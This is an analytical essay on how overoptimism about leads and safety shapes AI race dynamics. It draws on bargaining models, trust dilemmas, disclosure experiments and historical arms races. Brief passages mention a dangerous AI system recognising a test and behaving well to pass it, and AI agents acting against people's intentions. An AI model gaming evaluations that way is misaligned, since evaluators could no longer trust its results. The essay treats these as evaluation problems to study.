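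Fey and Ramsay prove that the same reasoning rules out war in a class of games. Their proof assumes that the two sides start from the same probabilities and process their private information rationally, that war leaves them worse off overall than settling, and that both know when a war is about to begin. It also assumes that either side can prevent the war by choosing to negotiate, and that the terms don't depend on who backed down. If both still want to fight, at least one should realise it has overrated itself or underrated its opponent.

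The result still holds when leaders make some mistakes in reasoning. For example, a leader might notice good news when an adviser reports it but fail to infer bad news from the adviser's silence. Fey and Ramsay show that war remains impossible if leaders make only errors of this kind and never rule out the true situation.

Other errors do make fighting look better than it is. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) studies players who ignore the link between a rival's strength and their own chance of victory, much like the cursed players described earlier. In its simplest example, each player has resources worth either 1 or nothing, with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes everything. Suppose a rich player beats a poor one 90% of the time and another rich one half the time. Even if fighting costs nothing, a war is worth only 0.95 to a rich player, less than the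 1 it already has. A player who ignores the link overlooks that the biggest prizes come from the opponents who are hardest to beat. It multiplies an average chance of 70% by an average prize of 1.5, and expects 1.05.

### The dispute about who can stop a war

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that this class of games lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In one of their examples, war is worth 0.25 to each side, and a negotiated settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would prefer war, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first side can choose to negotiate, and the second then has to accept the 0.2. Both sides know everything in this example, so the absence of war has nothing to do with optimism.

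This objection is persuasive for AI. A laboratory can stop racing by itself, but its rival will slow down only on terms that look at least as good to it as racing, which is the condition in Fearon's model.

Slantchev and Tarar instead use a model in which one side makes a single offer and war follows if the other refuses. Suppose a developer offers its rival a share of the prize to end the race. Only the rival knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. As before, racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. A strong rival therefore accepts no less than 0.55 of the prize, and a weak one no less than 0.15.

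The rival always accepts a generous offer of 0.55, which leaves the proposer with 0.45. An offer of 0.15 leaves the proposer with 0.85 if the rival is weak, but a strong rival refuses it, and the resulting race is worth 0.15 to the proposer. The low offer has the higher expected payoff if the proposer puts the chance of a strong rival below about 57%. Slantchev and Tarar call the proposer optimistic in that case, and the rival optimistic if it is strong. By these definitions, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic.

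In their earlier article, Fey and Ramsay argued that such a war happens only because of the model's rules. Once the rival refuses, the proposer knows the rival is strong and would like to improve the offer, but the model doesn't allow this. Slantchev and Tarar answer that the argument fails if there are more than two levels of strength. A proposer whose lowest offer has failed may still think a very strong rival unlikely, and so prefer another risky offer to a safe one. They also show that if the proposer can always postpone war by reopening talks, it never has to concede anything.

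In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) object that Slantchev and Tarar define optimism as whatever leads to a risky offer, which makes their conclusion true by definition. They also point out that once the proposer has decided to make the risky offer, more optimism makes war less likely. In the AI example, a proposer that correctly puts the chance of a strong rival at 50% ends up racing half the time, while one that correctly puts it at 10% races only 10% of the time.

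That second objection depends on the proposer being right on average. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of being strong, but an overoptimistic proposer thinks the chance is 40%. A well-informed proposer would make the generous offer and avoid the race. The optimist makes the low offer, which leads to a race 80% of the time, and gets an average payoff of 0.29 instead of 0.45.

Fey and Ramsay then give both sides private information. A strong proposer now has a reason to make tough demands, because they show its strength. These demands sometimes fail, so war can break out even when both sides are almost completely pessimistic. In another example, the two sides put their own chances of winning at about 61% and 39%, which total slightly more than 100% before rounding, and still settle. Fey and Ramsay find that mutual optimism, under several definitions, is never both necessary and sufficient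 for war.

Fey and Ramsay are right that mutual optimism doesn't fully explain why rivals fail to agree, since two realistic developers could also fail. But they hold that optimism can result only from private information, which leaves out a developer that would overrate itself even if it knew everything its rival knows.

### Rivals that start from different beliefs

Private information and different starting beliefs affect a negotiation very differently. A developer has reason to reconsider its own view if a rival's confidence might come from secret test results, but not if it comes from a founder's temperament.

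A small change to the dice game shows the difference. Suppose Alice believes that the rules award ties to her, Bob believes that they award ties to him, and each knows that the other disagrees. If both roll a 6, both now want to play. Alice can work out that Bob has a 6, but she still wants to play because she expects to win the tie. The reasoning that ruled out playing on every other roll doesn't rule out playing on a 6.

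Two developers that each put their chance of winning at 70%, and agree to disagree, are in the same position. Even if either could impose an equal split of the prize, both would choose to race, because each values the race at 0.55 and an equal split at only 0.5.

In the summary of their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay state that their result extends to different starting beliefs, but they prove something narrower. They show that any finite game between players who start from the same probabilities and process information imperfectly is strategically equivalent to a game between rational players who start from different probabilities, and vice versa. The proof that war is impossible therefore carries over to different starting beliefs only if those beliefs correspond to the limited errors described above. Fey and Ramsay accept that other pairs of starting beliefs may lead to war, and they cite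 a 2004 model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam in which this happens.

Different beliefs can also delay a deal that both sides know they will eventually make. The economist Muhamet Yildiz studied negotiators who are too optimistic about their bargaining power. He found in 2003 that they agree at once if they will stay optimistic for long enough, since neither gains by waiting for the other to become more realistic. In his 2004 model, the negotiators learn as they bargain, and each may delay agreement because they expect new evidence to persuade the other side.

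Optimistic AI developers may delay an agreement because they have a lot of new evidence to wait for. Suppose a public test in six months will show which of two developers is ahead. They would then settle, with the leader getting 0.7 of the prize and the laggard 0.3. Waiting reduces each developer's payoff by 0.05. If both think they have an 80% chance of coming out ahead, each expects 0.62 from the later settlement, or 0.57 after subtracting the loss from waiting. Together they would demand 1.14 to settle today, which is more than the whole prize, so they wait. If they correctly believed their chances were even, each would expect 0.45 from waiting, and they could settle immediately. If no single test is decisive, optimists may delay again before every major release.

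Inspection can reveal private information, but it won't resolve a difference in starting beliefs unless the evidence is strong enough to change minds. Even rivals with accurate beliefs may find it hard to commit to an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and describes this difficulty as an even greater danger than private information. A developer that promises to share the benefits of winning may have little reason to keep its word once it has won.

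### Evidence from wargames

People seem to be overconfident in conflicts. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study that simulates overconfident states, suggests that overconfidence may be even stronger in groups and states than in individuals. If so, an AI laboratory or a government could be more optimistic than the people who work there.

Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested the connection between overconfidence and conflict in experimental wargames, published in 2006. Participants were overconfident about how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. This fits the idea that optimism makes people less willing to settle, but doesn't prove it. Men were both more overconfident and more likely to attack than women, so another difference between the sexes might explain part of the link.

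### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or a coordination game, each side prefers restraint as long as the other does too. An agreement to slow down can therefore last in a trust dilemma if each side is confident enough that the other will comply, without the threat or reward it would need in a prisoner's dilemma.

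*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, shows that either description can be correct. In its model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to develop artificial general intelligence receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

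A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs it c. If g is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a trust dilemma. A country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, because it then bears the cost anyway.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and leave differing perceptions to future work. Safety optimism is easy to add to their model. Suppose being first is worth 1, being second is worth 0.2, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. Then g is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the true cost is 0.30, well-informed countries face a trust dilemma. If they believe the cost is only 0.15, they think they face a prisoner's dilemma and act accordingly.

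The model also gives the minimum trust an agreement needs. If a country thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, restraint leaves it better off by c − g when the rival is careful and worse off by g when the rival accelerates. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if q is greater than g/c.

| Belief about the cost | Perceived cost | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice its true size | 0.60 | 40% |
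| Correct | 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.9 times its true size | 0.27 | 89% |
| 0.8 times its true size or less | 0.24 or less | No amount is enough |

Even mild safety optimism therefore makes an agreement more fragile, and slightly stronger optimism makes it impossible without penalties. Optimism in just one country is enough to have these effects. If a country judges the risk correctly but knows that its rival underestimates it, it will expect the rival to accelerate and will accelerate too. If it wrongly assumes that the rival shares its view, it will hold back alone and probably come second.

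Lead optimism can also have the opposite effect, because a country that expects to win while keeping an agreement has less reason to break it. Suppose a country thinks it has a 75% chance of being first if both are careful, and a 90% chance if it accelerates while its rival stays careful. Its gain from cheating is then 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 instead of 0.24. Even if it also believes that the loss from cheating is only 0.15, it prefers restraint when its rival is careful.

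Whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on how soon a country expects artificial general intelligence to arrive. Abraham and colleagues extend the model to countries that choose a speed and keep to it, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI until then. A country that perceives a cost of 0.15 gains 0.09 by accelerating if the technology arrives in the current round. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint is worthwhile for that country when careful development earns at least 0.01 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 0.09 more. For a country that perceives a cost of 0.30, restraint becomes easier to sustain as the technology gets closer. News that advanced AI is imminent could therefore make cautious governments keener on an agreement and optimistic ones less willing to keep it.

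### Well-informed states and optimistic ones

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. But losing control of a technology that could overwhelm any army would be disastrous. A rival might also go to war to stop its development, and whoever controlled it within a democracy could overthrow that democracy. States that understand all this should prefer that nobody builds it.

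Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who accept the military premise but ignore what follows from it, and weaker against those who accept it but believe that control will be easy. Katzke and Futerman assume informed, rational states and take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They suggest that two states could establish trust by showing each other that they are rational. But a state can reason well from a mistaken estimate of the risk, so its rival would also need to know that estimate.

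Whether an agreement to slow down works can depend on how likely a country thinks it is to lose control of its AI. In one example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of Chinese development to 8%. But if it believed the risk of losing control was only 4%, it would go ahead despite the same agreement.

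They also mention that a rival's optimism could sometimes help keep the peace. A state that expects to lose the race may attack its opponent's data centres before the opponent wins. A state that thinks it has a good chance of winning has less reason to risk an attack. Mutual lead optimism might therefore make an attack less likely, but also make it harder to agree on how to share the benefits.

Abraham and colleagues compare fast development with slower development, and assume that somebody will succeed in the end. The comparison changes if the alternative is not to build the technology at all. Suppose that winning is worth W more than a world without superintelligence and that a disaster is worse than that world by D. If its rival holds back, a developer that puts the risk of disaster at r gains from building alone only if (1 − r)W is greater than rD, or

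r < W/(W + D).

Above this threshold the race is a trust dilemma. The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% for a developer that considers the two equally important. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the true risk is 20%. A developer that believes the risk is 0.4 times its true size puts it at 8%, which is below the threshold, so it wants to build even if nobody else does.

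This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to a rival, although that is often the main argument for racing. The harm from losing does affect how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose the true risk is 20%, a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. Well-informed developers will then hold back if they are at least 44% sure that their rival will. If losing is instead three times as bad, they need to be 62% sure. A developer that fears losing more can still keep an agreement, but it will want better evidence that its rival is keeping it too.

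## Correcting beliefs through disclosure and inspection

Laboratories could help correct overoptimism by publishing what their models can do, or inspectors could check what each laboratory has built and how safe it is. This could make a race safer if overoptimism was making it more dangerous, but accurate information can also make developers less careful. For example, two rivals that each thought they were comfortably ahead may start cutting back on safety once they learn that they are nearly level.

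### How surely a small advantage wins

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the effect of information on a race between two states. Their article is the published version of the draft that added luck to the Armstrong model. As before, each state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. A state that outperforms its rival by an amount a wins with probability

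1/(1 + exp(−ma)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the slightest advantage guarantees a win, as it does in the Armstrong model.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governments then came to see the race as much more decisive, and that this made it more dangerous.

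They compare the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. Unknown capabilities are never more dangerous than private ones. Whether public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones depends on m. In their main numerical example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public information is then safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. (The difference disappears again in a completely decisive race, where the Armstrong formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases.)

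Public information has two opposite effects. Rivals that turn out to be far apart compete less, while rivals that turn out to be close cut safety to get ahead. How much close rivals cut depends on decisiveness. If two states are exactly equal and know it, the model gives a safety level of

s = 2/(em),

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, they take every precaution when m is 2, but choose only 0.2 when m is 10 and 0.04 when m is 50. When capabilities are private, a weak state cuts safety because it assumes it is behind, and it goes on doing so even when luck matters more. Risk therefore falls more slowly as decisiveness falls.

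Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is useful early in a technology's development and dangerous near the end. This complicates AI policy, because governments are most likely to demand openness once powerful systems seem close.

### Correcting beliefs about the lead

The states in this model have no systematic bias. In the earlier two-move race, which is completely decisive, correcting the leader's belief lowered the risk from 70% to 50% when only the leader overrated its position, but correcting both developers' beliefs raised the risk from 40% to 50% when both were optimistic. The next table shows results for a race in which luck also plays a part. The true gap is 0.3, enmity is 1, and each optimist overrates its position by 0.1. Both developers choose their safety levels at the same time, as in the published model, but that model does not include the biases.

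| What the developers believe | Risk when m = 10 | Risk when m = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right about the gap | 71% | 75% |
| Only the leader is optimistic, and each knows the other's view | 67% | 81% |
| Both are optimistic, and each knows the other's view | 57% | 5% |
| Both are optimistic, and each assumes the other agrees | 69% | 94% |

Correcting the leader's beliefs when it is the only optimistic developer lowers the risk from 81% to 75% in the very decisive race, but raises it from 67% to 71% in the less decisive one. There, an overconfident leader's extra caution makes it win less often but makes its wins safer.

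When m is 50, correcting two optimists can greatly raise or greatly lower the risk. If they know each other's views, the leader takes every precaution, while the laggard thinks it is only 0.2 behind and expects to win with a safety level of 0.73. The laggard is really 0.3 behind, so the leader usually wins, and even the laggard's victories are fairly safe. Correcting both developers changes this behavior and raises the risk from 5% to 75%.

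If each developer instead assumes that the other agrees with it about the gap, the laggard expects the leader to choose a safety level of 0.18 and takes almost no precautions itself. The leader actually chooses 0.36, so the laggard wins 89% of the time. Correcting both developers' beliefs about the gap then lowers the risk from 94% to 75%. Telling each developer only what the other believes would instead lower it to 5%, although both would still be wrong about the gap. These extreme numbers depend on the details of the model, but a government planning a disclosure rule should ask whether rivals will learn the facts, each other's beliefs, or both.

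Better knowledge of the gap could also help rivals reach a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only for certain gap sizes. Rivals that misjudge the gap may miss an available bargain or make one that won't last.

### Correcting beliefs about the danger

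Correcting safety optimism has a more consistent effect. Suppose two equal rivals believe that the risk of disaster is k times its true value. The formula for equal rivals becomes

s = 1 + 2/(em) − 1/k.

When enmity is 1 and m is 4, well-informed rivals choose a safety level of 0.5. Overoptimistic rivals with k = 0.8 choose 0.25, so correcting their beliefs lowers the risk from 75% to 50%. Correcting beliefs would raise the risk only if the developers had been too pessimistic.

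Developers may also be wrong about decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make developers cut safety needlessly. If two equal rivals with an enmity of 1 believe that m is 10 when it is really 5, they choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the risk rises from 60% to 80%. The article's example of hype was excitement about language models in the early 2020s, when experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now, but developers can still overestimate the value of a month's lead.

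An evaluation of an AI model should therefore be judged by which belief it changes. Testing whether a model's safeguards can be broken mainly informs developers about danger, while a public ranking of models mainly shows them how far ahead the leader is and may encourage close rivals to race harder. Some evaluations do both. If evaluators report that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks, they warn everyone about the technology but also tell competitors how good the model is. They could reveal less to competitors by describing the danger publicly and giving the detailed scores only to the developer and a regulator.

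### Telling firms about their competitors

Two large field experiments have tested how companies respond when someone corrects their beliefs about competitors. In the first, reported in *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), the Bank of Italy asked roughly 3,080 firms what share of similar companies used AI or robots. It then told a randomly chosen half the figure for their sector and size from the previous year's survey. All the firms then forecast their competitors' use of these technologies in 2027 and described their own plans.

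Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries. They asked only about investment in AI, with separate questions about competitors at home and in Germany, France and Italy.

| | Italy | Twelve EU countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate of competitors | 24.6 percentage points | 14 points at home, 7 abroad |
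| Expected future share of competitors at home, without the information | 19.3% | 23.6% |
| The same, with the information | 27.4% | 27.9% |
| Firms' own plans, without the information | 37.6% plan to use robots | 8.3% of investment to go to AI |
| The same, with the information | 44.3% plan to use robots | 10.1% of investment to go to AI |

The Italian firms' plans for AI, as opposed to robots, didn't change significantly, but Cullen and colleagues caution that the experiment couldn't rule out a modest effect. They suggest that many firms were already planning to use AI, and that competitors that are only experimenting with a technology put less pressure on others to follow.

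In the European study, when firms expected one percentage point more of their domestic competitors to invest in AI, they planned to devote an extra 0.57 percentage points of their own investment to it. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect. Baumann and colleagues also found that firms in every country thought companies in the three big economies invested more than those at home, although in half of the countries domestic companies invested more.

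The size of the errors is somewhat uncertain because the "true" figures also came from surveys. The Italian figure was several months old and included firms that only planned to adopt the technology by the end of 2024. Both experiments measured firms' plans, which some firms may never have carried out.

These firms showed a form of lead optimism: they thought their competitors were further behind than they really were. Correcting this belief made them want to move faster, which is the effect one would fear in a race between AI developers. But the firms in the experiments use AI, and most play no part in building it. Over half of those in the European sample had fewer than 15 employees and little reason to track their competitors. A frontier laboratory can try its rivals' models on the day they are released, so there is no reason to expect it to misjudge anything comparable by 14 or 25 points.

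The firms may also have responded for a reason that doesn't apply to frontier developers. If many similar companies have bought a technology, it is probably profitable, and a firm may want it even if it isn't afraid of falling behind. An AI laboratory has already decided that AI is worth building, so it would use news about a rival mainly to judge its position in the race. Both studies looked for signs of competitive pressure by comparing markets. The European study found that firms responded more strongly in less concentrated markets, as we would expect if they were reacting to competitive pressure. The Italian study found the opposite pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

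### When a correction only half works

The experiments also measured how far firms moved their estimates towards a figure that contradicted them. The Italian firms gave the new figure a weight of 0.26 and the European firms about 0.35, with the rest going to their earlier belief. A European firm that had guessed 10% and then learned that the answer was 40% would typically have moved to about 20%. These weights are close to those from experiments on inflation and house prices.

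Partly correcting lead optimism can be worse than not correcting it at all. When only the leader in the two-move race is optimistic, small errors are the most dangerous. For example, suppose a leader overestimates its lead by 0.06. If it is told its true lead and gives that information a weight of 0.35, its error shrinks to 0.039, but the risk rises from 70% to 73.5%.

Safety optimism doesn't have this problem. If the two equal rivals with k = 0.8 give the truth a weight of 0.35, k rises to 0.87 and the risk falls from 75% to 65%. Evaluators who can't expect developers to believe them completely will therefore do more good with evidence about danger than about who is ahead.

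### When rivals read the same evidence differently

Inspectors can establish facts such as how many chips a data centre contains or whether a laboratory ran the tests it promised, but two rivals may still draw different conclusions from those facts. Suppose two developers are about to deploy the same new kind of system. One thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, and the other thinks the chance is 50%. Inspectors run a test that a dangerous system fails 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time.

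If the system fails, the first developer raises its estimate to 47% and the second to 89%. If it also fails a second, independent test, the estimates rise to 88% and 98%. Different starting beliefs matter less as evidence accumulates, provided that the developers agree about what the tests measure.

They may not agree. If the first developer thinks that even safe systems fail the test 60% of the time, one failure raises its estimate only to 13%, and two raise it to 16%. Even an honest test can widen the gap between the developers' estimates. Suppose the system passes, and the first developer accepts the test and lowers its estimate to about 2%. The second suspects that a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well, and so pass 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a safe one. Its estimate rises from 50% to 51%.

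*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the same problem between countries, where what one side considers sensible hedging can look like aggression to the other. An inspector might report that a country has built far more computing capacity than it uses. Its government may see the spare capacity as insurance, while its rival may see it as preparation for a sprint. The essay adds that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians can read the same uncertainties differently even within one government.

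One solution is for the two developers to agree, before anyone knows a test's result, to delay deployment if the system fails. When both accept the test, the first developer sees a 17% chance of failure, so it expects to give up little by making the promise. The second sees a 45% chance, so it considers the promise valuable. Their disagreement makes the deal easier to reach, much as differing opinions make people willing to bet against each other. The deal works only if they choose the test together and neither can reinterpret the result afterwards.

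Another difficulty with inspection is that an inspector who examines a rival's safety may also learn how capable its models are. If the other side gets that information, private capabilities become public, which is dangerous in a decisive race between close rivals. An independent assessor could avoid this by examining everything but reporting only on safety.

### Outside assessors

AI companies already let outsiders assess some of their models and safety work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to protect against "blind spots", check the company's safety claims and make its risks more transparent. For a review by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic provided unpublished evidence by sharing existing internal documents, answering questions in writing and letting METR interview key employees.

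Access of this kind is better suited than a published test score to correcting optimism about safety, because someone who can read internal documents and question staff can find out whether a company ignored a warning or tested a safeguard only under easy conditions. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on how independent researchers could investigate cases where AI agents act against people's intentions, including the questions they should answer and the access they might need. Such investigations could reveal problems with a company's judgement that it would rather not find itself.

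Any limits on what assessors may publish matter, because other developers also need to learn about the danger. Redacting how capable a model is could keep a close rival from racing harder, but redacting a failed safeguard would leave other developers too optimistic about their own similar systems. Delaying a report does the most harm when a competitor is about to release a similar system. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but they also have a commercial interest in keeping bad news quiet, so it would help if someone outside the company decided which redactions were justified.

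An assessor that works with two rival companies could compare their precautions. If each company thought it was more careful than the other, the assessor would know that at least one was wrong, though confidentiality agreements might prevent it from telling them. It would also have to keep each company's secrets from the other and from outsiders. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. A rival could learn from a more successful attack how far behind it was.

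## Past competitors who misjudged their position

For some earlier technology races, archives now show what each side believed about its position and what that position actually was. It is less clear whether a mistaken belief caused a bad decision, because the people who held it usually had other reasons for what they did.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In between, Americans made many predictions about how long their monopoly would last. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects predictions by soldiers, scientists and politicians, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's predictions.

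| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953 |

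In July 1948, the CIA thought the American nuclear monopoly would probably last another five years, but it lasted 14 months. The agency repeated the forecast five days before the Soviet test. It was also too confident. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive) gives mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible", and the test came before then.

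The main mistake was about uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little usable ore. In January 1947, however, American intelligence learned that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. So much pure calcium could only be for making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month.

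CIA analysts saw that the reserves they had estimated couldn't support a project of this size. They concluded that the project was going badly rather than doubt their estimate, but the Soviet Union was already mining usable ore in the Urals. The overconfident managers described earlier reason in the same way when they blame outside conditions rather than doubt their researchers.

Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he knew how hard it had been to build the factories. These obstacles did slow the Soviet project. But Groves didn't account for Stalin's power to force resources into it however much civilians suffered, and he seems to have ignored the help it got from spies. Most physicists knew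 less about the obstacles and came closer to the right date.

Many forecasters were also vague about what they were predicting. A country might understand the physics years before it tested a bomb, and test a bomb years before it had a useful stockpile. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 often still said it in 1947 and 1949.

American officials overestimated their own arsenal as well. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a war plan from January 1946 that assumed 196 atomic bombs were available, when the country had about seven. The actual number was so secret that even the planners didn't know it.

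### The talks on international control

In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for putting atomic energy under international control. The United States would give up its advantages in stages. Inspectors would begin by surveying Soviet resources, and the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first. According to a Department of Energy history, American officials never considered making concessions on the overall proposal, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

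The American nuclear monopoly had just over three years left when Baruch spoke. Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials made policy believing that a Soviet bomb was many years away. Most looked no more than about a decade ahead, and many were certain that they could keep their lead for that long. They therefore weren't worried enough about an arms race to offer the Soviets more. This fits the bargaining model, in which a side that overestimates how well it would do without a deal asks for too much.

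However, the belief that the lead would eventually end was also a reason to negotiate. A 1946 official paper published by the State Department warned that American pre-eminence would wane and urged action before other countries had bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), on which Baruch based his plan, assumed that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Officials who expected a permanent monopoly would have had little reason to propose international control.

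Whatever their forecasts, American officials also had reason to keep the bomb because they were demobilising their army and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin also opposed letting in foreign inspectors.

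Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. Optimism about its lead probably made the United States less flexible, but an accurate forecast would probably not have led to an agreement.

Soviet officials had hinted since 1947 that they knew the secret of the bomb. Americans had little reason to believe them, because the Soviet Union could gain from bluffing. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the Americans learned of their mistake from a detection network that had been operating routinely only since the spring of 1949. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Four months later, he ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Learning that it had lost its lead seems to have made the United States race harder, much as the Italian firms planned to buy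 more robots once they knew what their competitors were doing.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

Germany started its nuclear programme in April 1939, well before the United States. By 1941 its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, had concluded that a bomb was possible but would take many years. Gottstein reports that Heisenberg thought building one during the war was beyond Germany's means, and probably its enemies'. In June 1942, the researchers told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. The government then gave up on building one, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall*.

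The physicists were reasonably accurate about Germany, since even the Americans needed about three and a half years and spent far more. But Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* recounts that the physicists had wrongly believed they were far ahead of the Allies in nuclear research. After Germany surrendered, the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The British report, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, says they were "completely staggered" when they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. They at first thought the news was a bluff to make Japan surrender.

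The German scientists held at Farm Hall seem to have judged the Allies by their own difficulties. In Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*, Horst Korsching remarks that the Americans must be capable of cooperation on a scale that would have been impossible in Germany. Similarly, CIA analysts later used the American project as their template for the Soviet one. Forecasters know their own project best, but a rival may have more money, better spies or a more ruthless government.

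Lead optimism probably played only a small part in Germany's 1942 decision. The physicists lacked time and resources, and would still have lacked them if they had known about the American project. Speer might have found them more resources if he had feared an American bomb, but Germany may not have had enough to spare.

The physicists later said instead that they had wanted to build only a peaceful reactor, or to keep the bomb from Hitler, which *Bomb Apologetics* calls a self-serving story. Others have used the recordings for their own purposes. Groves, for example, quoted them to defend the bombing of Japan, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. The physicists' first reactions are the best evidence of what they had believed, because they had not yet had time to agree on an explanation.

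### Multiple-warhead missiles

In the late 1960s, the United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. These missiles, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), favour whoever attacks first. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, 40 missiles with five warheads each could destroy 100 enemy missiles.

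The United States and the Soviet Union could have banned MIRVs in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but the first agreement, SALT I, reached in May 1972, did not restrict them. Within a few years, according to an official Defense Department history, large and accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs were becoming a real threat to America's land-based missiles.

Documents from the time show that American officials valued their lead. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of notes defending SALT I, points out that the United States had more warheads and that the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting American work on MIRVs. The later study *Diverting the Arms Race* finds that the White House wanted to restore American nuclear superiority but misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop MIRVs.

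The American lead was real, but the United States misjudged how long it would last. A government can measure its current lead correctly and still be wrong to reject a ban if the lead ends sooner than it expects. Suppose that each year in which a country alone has a weapon is worth 1 to it, each year in which both rivals have the weapon is worth −1, and a ban is worth 0. Over 15 years, a country that stays ahead for ten years gains 10 and loses 5, so it does better than under a ban. If its lead lasts only five years, it gains 5 and loses 10, so it does worse.

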